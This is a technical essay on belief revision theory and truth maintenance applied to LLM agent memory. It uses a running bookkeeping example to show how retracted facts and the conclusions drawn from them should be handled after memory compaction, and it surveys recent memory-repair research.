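Recovery is the most disputed of the six postulates. It holds because contraction never removes certain conditionals. If *K* contains *q*, it also contains "if *p*, then *q*", which follows from *q*. Removing that conditional would never help the agent give up *p*, because any set of beliefs that implies *p* with the conditional also implies *p* without it. The contracted set therefore still contains "if *p*, then *q*" for every old belief *q*, so adding *p* back restores all the old beliefs.

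Recovery sometimes gives the right result. Someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, seems to be back where she started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases where Recovery goes wrong. In the first, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. If a reliable source then reports that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. In the second, someone who believes that George is a mass murderer gives up the belief that he is a criminal, and later learns that he is a shoplifter. Because a shoplifter is a criminal, Recovery requires this person to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

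The same thing could happen to the bookkeeping agent. Suppose an email gives the supplier's account as number 4471 at Northern Bank. The manager then says that the supplier may not bank with Northern, so the agent gives up the belief that it does, and the account number as well. A month later, a letter confirms that the supplier does bank with Northern but doesn't give an account number. Under Recovery, the agent must again believe that the number is 4471, even though it never reread the email.

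Recovery is surprisingly hard to avoid when using belief sets. A natural substitute is Core-Retainment, under which the agent gives up a belief only if that belief contributes in some way to implying *p*. But any contraction of a belief set that satisfies Core-Retainment and the other basic postulates also satisfies Recovery, even though Core-Retainment looks weaker. Another candidate, severe withdrawal, avoids Recovery but has an odd consequence. For any two beliefs that are not truths of logic, such as that your car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, either giving up the first forces you to give up the second, or giving up the second forces you to give up the first, or both. The encyclopedia still lists finding a plausible contraction without Recovery as an open problem for belief sets.

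### Rereading the email

Monday's email is still in the mailbox, where the agent could reread it. Arguably, AGM offers no protection against this, because a contracted belief set holds no trace of the contraction. The agent would treat the email as new evidence and regain every belief it had given up.

The premise is correct because under Inclusion nothing new enters the set, so contraction cannot add the sentence "the manager withdrew this number". After the sensible contraction, the bookkeeper has the same belief set as an agent that knows the bank statement and the rule but never saw the email. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, similarly observes that a revised set contains *p* but not "it was informed that *p*". Some critics object to Inclusion because people usually give up a belief when they have learned something, and what they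 learned arguably belongs in the result.

AGM takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a new belief set, with no record of who supplied the sentence or when. A person or a program has to choose what to feed in, and so has to decide whether the email counts as new evidence. Someone who remembered the retraction would recognise the email as the message the retraction was about, but an agent that has lost the retraction has no reason to treat this email differently from any other.

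If the email does go in, the agent regains every belief it gave up. The agent does not believe that *a* is false, so revising by *a* is just expansion. Recovery and Inclusion together then give (*K* ÷ *a*) + *a* = *K*, which is Tuesday's belief set, including the refund.

In AGM, even an agent that has recorded that the number is *not* the supplier's will accept the number again when it rereads the email. Revision has its own Success postulate, *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p*, under which the agent accepts whatever it hears last. The best-known postulates for repeated revision, which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997, are stricter. Under the second, if *q* contradicts *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*. Let *p* be the manager's "that is not the number" and *q* the reread email. The agent ends up with the same beliefs as if the manager had never written, so the argument, if anything, understates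 the problem.

### Ways to keep a withdrawn belief out

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others replaced belief sets with belief bases. A base lists the beliefs an agent holds independently, and the agent's other beliefs are derived from these. Contraction removes beliefs from the base, and a derived belief disappears once the base no longer supports it. Recovery fails for bases, as the critics wanted. Suppose a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "it landed heads". Giving up the toss removes both, since a coin cannot land heads without a toss, and adding the toss back does not restore heads.

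The bookkeeper's base is *a*, *b* and the rule. Contracting by *a* leaves *b* and the rule, so the refund no longer follows, and the agent needs no ordering to remove it. But if the agent rereads the email and adds *a* again, it can derive the refund again. That reasoning would be correct if the number were right. The mistake is adding the number back, which a base does nothing to prevent.

The result of revising a belief base also depends on which beliefs it lists. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the belief about Smith independently, while Bob holds it because he believes she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her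 to vote against it. Similarly, an agent that has stored "the disputed refund arrived" as a separate memory will keep it when the account number is withdrawn. The truth maintenance systems described in the next section avoid this by recording which beliefs each conclusion came from.

Other researchers dropped the principle that the newest input is always accepted. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, an input changes the agent's beliefs only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences. Either method would make the agent reject the email's claim if the withdrawal had added "that is not the supplier's number" to the core or removed the number from the credible set. The agent then has to preserve the core or the credible set as carefully as its beliefs, and it needs a way to lift the block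 if the manager finds that the number was right.

In law, too, a newer rule does not automatically override an older one. Maranhão and colleagues list three criteria for resolving conflicts between rules, which favor the rule from the higher source, the later rule, and the more specific rule. The first criterion outranks the other two. By that standard, a supplier's email would not override the manager's instruction, however recently the agent had read the email.

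### Wrong from the start, or no longer true

A memory could also store a date with each belief, which matters a great deal for permissions. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revision, where the agent learns more about an unchanged world, from update, where the world has changed. Suppose you know there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you there is a book, you can conclude that there is no magazine. But if you hear that a colleague has just put a book there, you can't rule out the magazine, because it may already have been on the table.

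Katsuno and Mendelzon handled this by pairing each sentence with a time. In the first case, the agent learns ⟨book, *t*₁⟩, which rules out a magazine at *t*₁. In the second, it learns ⟨book, *t*₂⟩, which doesn't restrict what was true at *t*₁.

A retraction calls for revision. The manager's message did not change the supplier's account number, only what the agent knows about it.

A revocation calls for an update, because the manager's message itself ends the permission. Contracting by the permission would be a mistake, because the agent would lose the record that it had permission on Monday and Tuesday. If a customer complained about a reminder sent on one of those days, the agent couldn't explain why the reminder was sent.

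Dates also help when the agent rereads an old message. If Monday's grant is properly dated, the agent can conclude that it had permission on Monday, which is true and does not conflict with Wednesday's revocation. This works only while the revocation is still in the agent's memory, because an agent has to assume that a permission lasts until somebody ends it.

The email and the retraction contradict each other about what the supplier's account number was on Monday, so dating the fact does not settle the conflict. The memory must also record when each message arrived and that the retraction refers to the email.

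Some messages that end a permission work like retractions rather than revocations in this sense, because they mean the permission was never valid. For example, the manager might write that the assistant who gave the permission to send reminders never had the authority to give it. Lawyers make the same distinction. According to Maranhão and colleagues, removing a rule from a code normally takes effect from then on, and the old rule may still apply to earlier events. A court that finds a defect in how a rule was made can annul it from the day of its enactment or only from the day of the ruling, depending on how serious the defect is. The word "revocation" alone does not show whether a withdrawal is retroactive, because lawyers sometimes use it alongside "annulment". A record of a withdrawal should therefore include the date from which it takes effect. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo likewise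 had to add explicit time to their AGM-based model of legislation to handle retroactive changes.

### An agent memory built on the theory

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies this theory to Kumiho, a memory system for AI agents. Kumiho stores each memory as an item with a series of versions. The versions never change, but a movable tag marks the current one, and the agent's belief base is the content of all the tagged versions. To revise a belief, the system writes a new version and moves the tag to it. To give up a belief without replacing it (contraction), the system either removes the tag from every version that contains the belief or marks the item as deprecated, which hides the item from the agent's searches. The old versions stay in storage, where a human operator can still find them.

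Park's claims about the postulates fall into three groups:

| Status | Postulates |
|---|---|
| Satisfied, according to Park | Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality for revision; Relevance and Core-Retainment for contraction |
| Rejected on purpose | Recovery |
| Left open | Superexpansion and Subexpansion, which govern revision by "*p* and *q*" |

Recovery fails because adding a withdrawn belief back creates a new version containing only that belief. Anything else in the old version stays hidden until someone moves the tag back. Proving the two open postulates would require an entrenchment ordering, and Park finds no obvious one. For example, ranking beliefs by recency seems right for a user's preferences, but ranking them by the amount of supporting evidence seems better for facts.

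Two of the claims in the first group, Relevance and Core-Retainment, do not hold for contraction as Park defines it. Relevance, Hansson's replacement for Recovery, lets an agent remove a belief only if it helps to imply the one the agent is giving up. A version in Kumiho can hold several beliefs, and contraction hides all of them. If one version contains the supplier's account number and postal address, withdrawing the number also hides the address, although the address does not help to imply the number. Park admits in the proof that restoring such a belief would not restore the withdrawn one, but treats being stored together as sufficient for relevance. The proof of Core-Retainment has the same gap. Both postulates hold if each version contains a single belief, which Park allows as an option.

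Vacuity fails in Park's own worked example, where a user who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones and the system replaces the old preference. In the simple logic Park uses for the proofs, two different stored statements never contradict each other, so under Vacuity the memory should keep both preferences. Replacing the old one is plainly better, but to justify it the logic would need a rule such as "at most one current preference per topic", which Park says it cannot express. Park reports that the software passed all 49 scenarios in a test of the claimed postulates, but that cannot outweigh a counterexample in the paper.

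The larger difficulty for the bookkeeper is that Kumiho's contraction applies only to what a version explicitly contains. If the agent stored the refund as a separate item, the refund stays current after the account number is retracted. The system can list the items that depend on the number if the agent recorded the links, but the agent has to decide what to do about each. A second copy of the number in different words could also stay current, because Park leaves it to the agent to put equivalent statements into the same form.

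Kumiho keeps the trace that an AGM belief set lacks. It records every movement of a tag, so an operator can look up what the agent believed last Tuesday and see when that changed. But revision, as Park defines it, does not check this history first. If an agent rereads Monday's email and stores the account number again, the number becomes current again, even though Wednesday's withdrawal is on record.

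## Recording reasons so that conclusions fall with their premises

Kumiho leaves the refund in place after deleting the account number, because its contraction removes only the belief the agent names. To carry the withdrawal through to the conclusions that depended on that belief, a program needs a record of what the agent based each conclusion on. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, described in 1979, kept such a record. It tracked which conclusions still had a reason behind them but, despite its name, never checked whether anything was true.

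### Nodes, justifications and labels

A truth maintenance system works beside a problem solver, which does the reasoning. In an AI agent, the problem solver would be the language model. Whenever the model draws a conclusion, it reports the step to the truth maintenance system, which records the step and works out what the agent should now believe. The system doesn't interpret what statements mean, so it can't detect a conflict between two statements unless the model reports one.

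Each statement gets a node, and each step of reasoning gets a justification. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a justification as (*I*, *O*, *c*). The inlist *I* holds the statements that the conclusion *c* relies on, and the outlist *O* holds statements that would defeat it. The justification is valid if the agent believes everything on the inlist and nothing on the outlist. A node is IN if it has a valid justification and OUT otherwise. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, so it is always IN.

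When a node goes from IN to OUT, the agent stops believing the statement but does not start believing its negation, as in AGM contraction.

An outlist lets the agent believe something until it learns otherwise. The bookkeeper could record its permission to send reminders with Monday's message on the inlist and "the manager has revoked this" on the outlist. When the manager revokes the permission on Wednesday, the revocation becomes IN and the permission becomes OUT. Monday's message stays IN because the manager did write it.

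### The account number, with and without a receipt

The bookkeeper can treat the account number the same way, believing the email unless the manager withdraws the number. The table shows two versions of Wednesday. In one, the agent also has a bank receipt showing that the supplier refunded the deposit.

| Statement | Justified by | Tuesday | Wednesday | Wednesday, with a receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
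| Monday's email gives this number | Premise | IN | IN | IN |
| The manager has withdrawn the number | Premise from Wednesday | OUT | IN | IN |
| The number is the supplier's | The email, unless the manager has withdrawn the number | IN | OUT | OUT |
| The bank statement shows a payment from this account | Premise | IN | IN | IN |
| A receipt shows the supplier's refund | Premise, if there is a receipt | OUT | OUT | IN |
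| The disputed refund arrived | The number and the bank statement, or the receipt | IN | OUT | IN |
| The dispute is closed | The refund | IN | OUT | IN |

When the manager's message arrives, the system goes through these steps:

1. It finds that the number's only justification is no longer valid, because a statement on the outlist has come IN.
2. It collects everything that depended on the number, directly or through other conclusions, and suspends those labels. Here that means the refund and the closed dispute.
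3. It looks for another valid justification for each suspended node, using only nodes whose labels it has already settled.
4. It labels a node IN if it finds one and OUT if it doesn't.

Without the receipt, the refund and the closed dispute both go OUT. The agent still knows that somebody paid, but not whether the supplier did. With the receipt, the search in step 3 succeeds and both conclusions stay. This works only if the receipt is independent of the account number. If the agent used that number to identify the payer on the receipt, the number belongs on that inlist too, and both conclusions go OUT despite the receipt.

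Rereading Monday's email changes nothing here, because the retraction is still IN and defeats the justification. A plain AGM belief set lacks this protection. The agent would also lose the protection if it withdrew the number by erasing the justification, which is how Doyle translates contraction into the system's terms. The labels on Wednesday would be the same, but the agent would restore the number and everything that followed from it the next time it read the email.

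Sometimes the problem solver reports that two beliefs conflict, but nobody says which statement was wrong. The system then traces the conflict back to beliefs that the agent holds by default, picks one, and defeats it by bringing a statement on its outlist IN. If the conflict rests on premises alone, the system leaves it unresolved.

### Beliefs that support each other

Suppose that on Tuesday evening the agent reads its own note that the dispute is closed, and records this as another reason to believe the refund arrived. Each statement now supports the other. After the retraction, labelling both statements IN or both OUT would satisfy every justification.

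Doyle's system does not let two statements stay IN by supporting only each other. Every IN node must have a noncircular argument, a finite series of steps that starts from premises and uses only nodes already reached. The refund has no such argument once the number is gone, so both statements go OUT.

Agents that compress their memory can easily create loops like this. An agent writes "refund received" in a summary, then reads that line a week later and takes it as evidence. If it stores the line as a premise, the truth maintenance system cannot find the loop, and retracting the number no longer retracts the conclusion that the refund was received. A copy of a conclusion therefore has to keep the conclusion's justification.

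### Labelling conclusions with their assumptions

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer, who worked on programs for troubleshooting electronic circuits, needed to compare incompatible guesses about which part had failed. Like Doyle's, the system he describes in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) records justifications, but it also labels each statement with the minimal sets of assumptions that yield it.

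The bookkeeper has three assumptions:

- *A*: the email gives the right number.
- *B*: the bank statement is accurate.
- *C*: the receipt is genuine.

"The number is the supplier's" has the label {*A*}. "The refund arrived" has the label {*A*, *B*}, {*C*}, meaning it follows from *A* and *B* together and also from *C* alone. To find out whether it would still believe without the email that the refund arrived, the agent only has to check whether that label contains a set without *A*.

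If a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records the set as a "nogood". Suppose a bank directory lists the number as another firm's, and let *D* be the assumption that the directory is up to date. Then {*A*, *D*} is a nogood. The agent can still reason from either assumption alone but will not combine them. The system also goes through every label and removes any set that contains a nogood.

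The manager's retraction makes {*A*} a nogood, which empties the number's label and shrinks the refund's label to {*C*}, or to nothing if there is no receipt. The system deletes no statements or justifications. De Kleer recommends adding a separate assumption to any justification that someone may later retract, then contradicting that assumption to retract the justification. Erasing a justification takes much more work because the system has to recompute the labels of everything downstream. If the justification had helped to establish a nogood, the system may have to revisit every label it holds.

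If the manager finds on Friday that the number was right after all, the agent can add a new justification that rests on a new assumption, such as that the manager's second message is correct. But it must not create a new assumption each time it rereads Monday's email, or it will accept the retracted number again. De Kleer leaves it to the problem solver to recognise when two statements are the same, which is easy for equations but much harder for sentences in emails.

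This system needs no special check for circular reasoning. If two statements support only each other, neither has a set of assumptions to pass to the other, so both labels stay empty.

The labels themselves can become a problem. In an example of de Kleer's, one statement has the label {*A*, *B*}, {*B*, *C*, *D*} and another has {*A*, *C*}, {*D*, *E*}. A conclusion that needs both statements must combine each set from one label with each set from the other, which gives four combinations:

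- {*A*, *B*} with {*A*, *C*} gives {*A*, *B*, *C*}, which the system keeps.
- {*A*, *B*} with {*D*, *E*} gives {*A*, *B*, *D*, *E*}. The system drops it because {*A*, *B*, *E*} is a nogood in the example.
- {*B*, *C*, *D*} with {*A*, *C*} gives {*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*}. The system drops it because the smaller set {*A*, *B*, *C*} is enough.
- {*B*, *C*, *D*} with {*D*, *E*} gives {*B*, *C*, *D*, *E*}, which the system keeps.

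Without that pruning, labels grow exponentially. Suppose the bookkeeper concludes that the firm has paid all ten of its suppliers, and has two independent proofs of each payment. The label for that conclusion contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, whereas Doyle's system would need 21 justifications. De Kleer argues that the method is practical even with a thousand assumptions, partly because in many problems most combinations are contradictory. I expect less pruning in ordinary bookkeeping, where true records rarely contradict one another, but labels also stay short when most facts have a single source.

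### Harman's case for forgetting reasons

Both systems assume that reasons are worth keeping, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that keeping them is mostly not worthwhile for people.

Harman contrasts two theories of belief revision. Under the foundations theory, you should hold a belief only as long as you have an adequate justification for it, so you must keep track of your justifications. Under the coherence theory, already believing something is itself some reason to keep believing it, and you change your mind when doing so makes your beliefs fit together well enough to be worth the disruption. Harman, Bienkowski, Salem and colleagues (1987) tried to make this trade-off measurable in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*.

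Harman argues that the foundations theory demands too much of memory because it requires people to keep track of their reasons for what they believe. He holds that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" (quoted in Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022, *In Defense of Clutter*), a principle he also uses against the idea that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Keeping track of reasons would mean storing "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises" (quoted in Millgram 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*) and all the steps in between. People can't do this, so if the foundations theory were right, they would have to give up most of what they believe, which seems absurd.

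Harman does allow for retractions. Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book that, under the coherence theory, you should abandon a belief when you positively believe that your reasons for it were no good. A bookkeeper who remembers that the refund rested only on the account number should therefore give up the belief about the refund, just as in Doyle's system. The theories differ when the bookkeeper has forgotten this, because Harman would then let the bookkeeper keep the belief.

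Feldman proposes a middle course. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had recently corrected him. This knowledge gave him a new justification in place of the forgotten one. A belief that next Sunday would be sunny would be unjustified if he had neither a forecast nor a general reason of this kind to support it.

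An agent could trust its summaries in the same way, but that trust is a poor substitute for the original reason when a retraction arrives. "My summaries are usually right" remains true after the manager withdraws the account number, so it still supports the refund. An agent whose memory has lost a correction will also believe that nobody has corrected it.

Millgram disputes the claim about how much effort storing reasons takes. It is hard for people but easy to program a computer to do. When you delete a belief, the program follows pointers to the beliefs it supported and deletes any that lack independent support. Coherence may be far harder to compute. If it depends on how strongly beliefs support each other through every possible path, measuring it includes solving the network reliability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Millgram's comparison is tentative because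 Harman never defined coherence exactly.

### Gärdenfors and Doyle

Peter Gärdenfors, one of the three founders of AGM, took Harman's side. Doyle quotes him as writing, in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990), "It is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". Gärdenfors adds that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs would stay justified anyway.

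He also thought a separate record of reasons might be unnecessary, because epistemic entrenchment could supply them. On this approach, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first also removes the second. For example, an ordering that makes the bookkeeper drop the refund along with the account number already shows that the refund rested on the number.

Doyle answers that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two approaches require. Updating beliefs with justifications that have no outlists takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With outlists it can take exponential time, but so can revision by a fixed entrenchment ordering. A fixed ordering also can't capture reasons, because the ordering has to change whenever the agent finds a new one. Doyle didn't know exactly how long those changes take, but argued that they must take roughly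 as long as updating the reasons themselves.

Entrenchment also handles multiple reasons badly. If the bookkeeper has both the account match and the receipt, she could give up either and keep the refund conclusion, so neither is a reason for it by Gärdenfors's definition. Once she retracts the account number, the receipt becomes a reason, and something has to rearrange the entrenchment ordering to reflect that. Doyle's system would already have the receipt recorded as a justification.

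Doyle concedes that people do not reason like his program, but sees no need for a useful program to copy them. An agent can also record a reason without acting on it every time. Doyle shows how to build Harman's policy into a truth maintenance system. When the agent first adopts a belief, it adds an extra justification with an empty inlist and the outlist "someone has directly challenged this belief". The belief then persists by default. This policy would serve the bookkeeper badly, because the manager challenged the account number but never mentioned the refund, so the belief about the refund would persist.

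*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, so the dispute between them is partly about storage rather than about which changes of mind are possible. Even when two theories are equivalent, one can be much harder to write down. A summary has room for "This rests on the account number in Monday's email" but not for an entrenchment ordering over every combination of beliefs.

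### Applying Harman's argument to summaries

Keeping conclusions in a summary but dropping the reasons for them is almost exactly what Harman advises. Suppose the manager's retraction comes on Friday instead of Wednesday. On Thursday, the software compacts the history, and the summary includes the claim that the disputed refund arrived. On Friday, the manager writes that the account number was wrong. The agent has no record that its conclusion about the refund depended on that number, so it does not positively believe that its reasons were bad. It continues to believe the refund arrived, which is not irrational by Harman's standard.

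Harman's point about clutter does apply to some extent inside the context window. In the ConPACT tests, gpt-oss-120b wrote summaries of about 600 tokens with OpenClaw's prompt. If such a summary contained 20 conclusions and used 15 tokens to give the reasons for each, the reasons would take up half of it. Most of them would never matter because, as Gärdenfors says, retractions are rare.

Unlike Harman's forgetful person, an agent can easily store its reasons outside its context window. The software can keep justifications in a file, put a short reference to them in the summary, and follow the links itself when a retraction arrives. The clutter argument therefore counts only against putting every reason in the context window.

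Another option is to reconstruct the links when they are needed instead of storing them. If the full transcript survives, the agent could search it after each retraction and work out what it had concluded from the withdrawn fact. Since retractions are rare, the agent would seldom have to do this work, which fits Gärdenfors's argument. But the method depends on the model having written down its reasoning. If Tuesday's transcript contains the bank statement followed by "the refund arrived", a search for conclusions drawn from Monday's email could easily miss that one.

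### What a summary must carry

For a retraction to reach its consequences after compression, the summary, or a record that the software can reach from it, must contain:

1. **An identifier for each ground that someone might take back.** It has to be specific enough for a later message to match, such as the account number itself and the email it came from. "Supplier details" is too vague.
2. **The minimal sets of such grounds behind each conclusion it keeps.** This is the conclusion's label in de Kleer's sense. The sets should include any doubtful step of reasoning, such as the assumption that a payment from this account must be the refund, because the manager may later say that the payment was for something else.
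3. **The withdrawals already made, and what each applies to.** Otherwise a ground can return from an old copy and bring its conclusions with it.

For the bookkeeper, one line could cover the second item: "The disputed refund arrived, based on either the bank receipt alone or the bank statement together with the supplier's account number from Monday's email."

Labels suit summaries better than chains of justifications because they still work when the intermediate steps are lost. In Doyle's system, "the dispute is closed" points to the refund, which points to the account number. If a summary keeps the closed dispute but drops the refund, the link to the account number is lost. A label connects the closed dispute directly to the email, the bank statement and the receipt.

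Some mistakes in a label do more harm than others. If the summary leaves out the receipt, the agent will doubt a refund that did arrive, and someone will have to check. If it keeps the bank statement but leaves out the account number, the refund will appear to rest on the bank statement alone, and the agent will still believe it arrived after the retraction. A summarising model that is unsure whether a conclusion depended on something should therefore list it.

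The agent also needs to process a withdrawal before it compacts. In the original week the retraction came on Wednesday and compaction on Thursday, so the agent could drop the refund first and then write in its summary that it did not know whether the money had come. If it compacts first, it may save the refund as a finding and lose the link it would have used to remove it.

None of this undoes what the agent has already done. If it told the supplier on Tuesday that the dispute was closed, the supplier still has that message after the refund is marked OUT. The record has to link the message to the refund for anyone to notice that the message needs correcting.

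Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to the memory of language-model agents and do record links of this kind. One type of link connects a memory to a claim it supports, and another connects a claim to a decision that used it. When new evidence replaces a memory, the system marks the old memory "superseded", the claims it supported "needs verification" and the decisions that used those claims "historical only". It keeps the original text of all of them, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

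As published, the algorithm does not check for other support. It would mark the refund "needs verification" whether or not the bookkeeper had a receipt, and if several links lead to the same memory, it applies the most severe mark. When the agent searches for current information, a memory marked "needs verification" still gets a small bonus, though less than an active memory gets. An agent could therefore keep using a refund that had lost its only basis.

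The harder problem is identifying the links between conclusions and their premises. Wang, Liu and colleagues supplied these links by hand in their tests and left extracting them from raw text to later work. A working agent would have to record on Tuesday that the refund depends on the account number, before anyone has given it a reason to doubt the number.

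## Whether agents withdraw what followed from a retracted fact

An agent could do without recorded links if its model identified which conclusions a retraction undermines. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this under easy conditions in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* They asked a model a question, withdrew part of the evidence and asked again, leaving the original evidence and the model's first answer in the context window. They used ten publicly downloadable models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

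### Conclusions that models drop too readily

In the simplest test, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority, and the answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In a matching case, they give the highest score to someone else, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

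Before the withdrawal, the models almost always answered correctly. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1 per cent of the cases where the answer should change. Where the answer should stay because one of its two reasons still held, they were right in only 46.7 per cent of cases and gave up the correct answer in the rest.

The models behind that average differed widely. Qwen3-14B was right in every case where the answer should change but in only 17 per cent of cases where it should stay the same, as if any withdrawal were a reason to choose someone else. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, scored 97 and 91 per cent respectively.

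Some cases in ProofWriter, a logic test, involve a conclusion that still holds after one of the facts supporting it is withdrawn. For example, the model reads that Anne is blue, that Anne is kind, and that all blue people and all kind people are quiet, which gives it two separate reasons to conclude that Anne is quiet. If the researchers withdraw the statement that she is blue, the conclusion still follows from her being kind. On cases like this, accuracy fell from 53 to 29 per cent.

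The bias does not appear in every test. In a test about where people have moved to, the models scored slightly lower when the answer should change (56 per cent) than when it should stay the same (65 per cent). In ProofWriter and the other logic test, the right answer after a change is always "Unknown", so a model that answers "Unknown" whenever evidence disappears will seem good at revising its answers.

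Asking models for a short written reason before the answer raised accuracy on the priority test from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent where the answer should stay the same, and lowered it by about one point where the answer should change. The written reasons show that some models mistakenly treated a candidate's loss of priority as a reason against choosing that candidate. They excluded the candidate and compared only the other two.

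Instructions helped much less. Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the old answer if it still had support. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be careful. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a task, brought all five to about 99 per cent or more on the priority test. But it added only 2 to 6 points on the other three tests, so the models may mostly have learned the priority task.

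This kind of mistake would lead the bookkeeper to doubt a refund that did arrive, which is less harmful than still believing in one that no longer has any basis. The more harmful mistake has little chance to occur in the priority test because the researchers repeat the question right after the retraction, which nobody does for an agent that stored its conclusion a week earlier.

### Conclusions that stay in memory

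In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested stored conclusions by simulating an assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, about invented companies, ports and suppliers. As the facts arrived, a model applied fixed rules to answer yes-or-no questions about them and stored each answer as a derived memory. Twenty steps after each wrong fact arrived, the software replaced it with the right one.

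When the software corrected the fact but left the outdated conclusion in memory, the model answered 90.7 per cent of later questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6 per cent. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same form gave 99.1 per cent, so the lower accuracy came from the old conclusion's content and not from the extra text.

The damage can be much worse. In a public test where the model must look up one fact to find the next, Chae and colleagues identified 38 cases in which an update made a stored intermediate answer wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was 55 per cent accurate in these cases with the outdated answer still stored, compared with 92 per cent with no intermediate answers stored.

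### Why an incomplete record can be enough

In the simulated assistant, only about a quarter of the memories derived from a fact were wrong after that fact was corrected. Recording every fact behind every conclusion, and re-deriving everything that depends on a fact when it changes, would therefore be mostly wasted effort there.

Chae and colleagues instead had a model list the memories that materially supported each conclusion when that conclusion was written. It listed about 70 per cent of the true dependencies. Missing links add up along a chain of reasoning, so in the longest chains, which had five levels, the listed links led to only half of the downstream memories. But they led to 95 to 100 per cent of the memories that needed repair, whatever the length of the chain. Random links, equal in number and accuracy, led to only about two thirds of these memories.

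This is because the model nearly always recorded a certificate, a set of premises whose values guarantee the conclusion regardless of the other premises' values.

A rule might, for example, give a discount to any customer that is a charity or a school. If a customer is both, being a charity is enough, so the agent can record that fact alone as its certificate for the discount. If the customer turns out not to be a school, the agent correctly does nothing, because no link leads from that fact to the discount. If the customer turns out not to be a charity, the agent follows the link and applies the rule again. It finds that the customer is a school, keeps the discount and records that fact as the new certificate.

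A threshold works similarly. Suppose the agent treats a supplier as reliable if at least two of its four references are good, and the first three are. Any two good references form a certificate, so the agent records the first and second. Losing the third doesn't affect the conclusion. If the first also turns out to be false, the agent counts again, finds only one good reference left and withdraws its conclusion. The opposite conclusion needs a larger certificate, because ruling out two good references takes three bad ones.

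Some conclusions depend on every one of their premises, so none can be left out of memory to save space. A positive conclusion from a rule that joins its premises with "and" needs all of them, just as a total of ten invoices needs all ten.

An agent that records a premise only if the conclusion would change without it will miss premises when the conclusion has more support than it needs. The customer would keep the discount if it were only a charity or only a school, so the agent would record neither fact. If both later proved false, the agent would have no link back to the discount. Gärdenfors's definition of a reason has the same weakness. Links recorded this way reached 83 to 85 per cent of the memories that needed repair.

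Chae and colleagues proved that certificates are sufficient for any series of corrections if the agent applies its rules correctly, the dependencies do not change, and each re-derivation uses all the premises, including those the agent never recorded as links.

The condition about using all the premises is hard to meet with compressed memory. A bookkeeper with a receipt could record only the receipt as the certificate for the refund, and would then be right to keep the refund on record after the manager retracts the account number. But if the receipt turns out to be forged, the agent must go back to the account number and the bank statement, and must also see that the manager withdrew the number. After compaction it may find none of this, or it may find Monday's email without the retraction and conclude again that the refund arrived. In the simulation, when a quarter of the required premises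 were hidden, the share of wrong memories that the links reached fell to 80 per cent.

A certificate corresponds to just one of the sets in de Kleer's labels, which is enough only while the full store remains available.

Certificates cut the number of re-derivations by about half, but asking a model to find the links used around 100,000 tokens per simulation to save about 2,500. For short yes-or-no questions, re-deriving everything would use fewer tokens.

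### Six systems that follow the links

Several research systems already trace what a change affects. PACMI, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, marks the memories and decisions that relied on an outdated fact. Tether, presented in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), serves agents that must check software and other objects before publishing them. *Stashbird* (Biringa, Yannul and colleagues, 2026) describes a general memory for conversations. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) validates its benchmark with HoldMem, a memory built for that purpose with known strengths and weaknesses. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with an agent that rejoins a team after others have changed the plan. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) covers a wider range of stored material, including summaries and learned procedures.

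| System | What it records | What a withdrawal triggers | Where the links come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | Links from memories to claims and decisions | It marks everything downstream as doubtful or historical | Annotators |
| Tether | The exact versions behind each check result | It shows affected results as unsettled each time the agent reads them | The model that writes the memory |
| Stashbird | The pieces of conversation behind each fact | It removes facts with no source left | Test data, in the deletion experiments |
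| HoldMem | A value, the records it cites and a key for detecting changes | It derives the value again | The model's citations, or all records from the same source |
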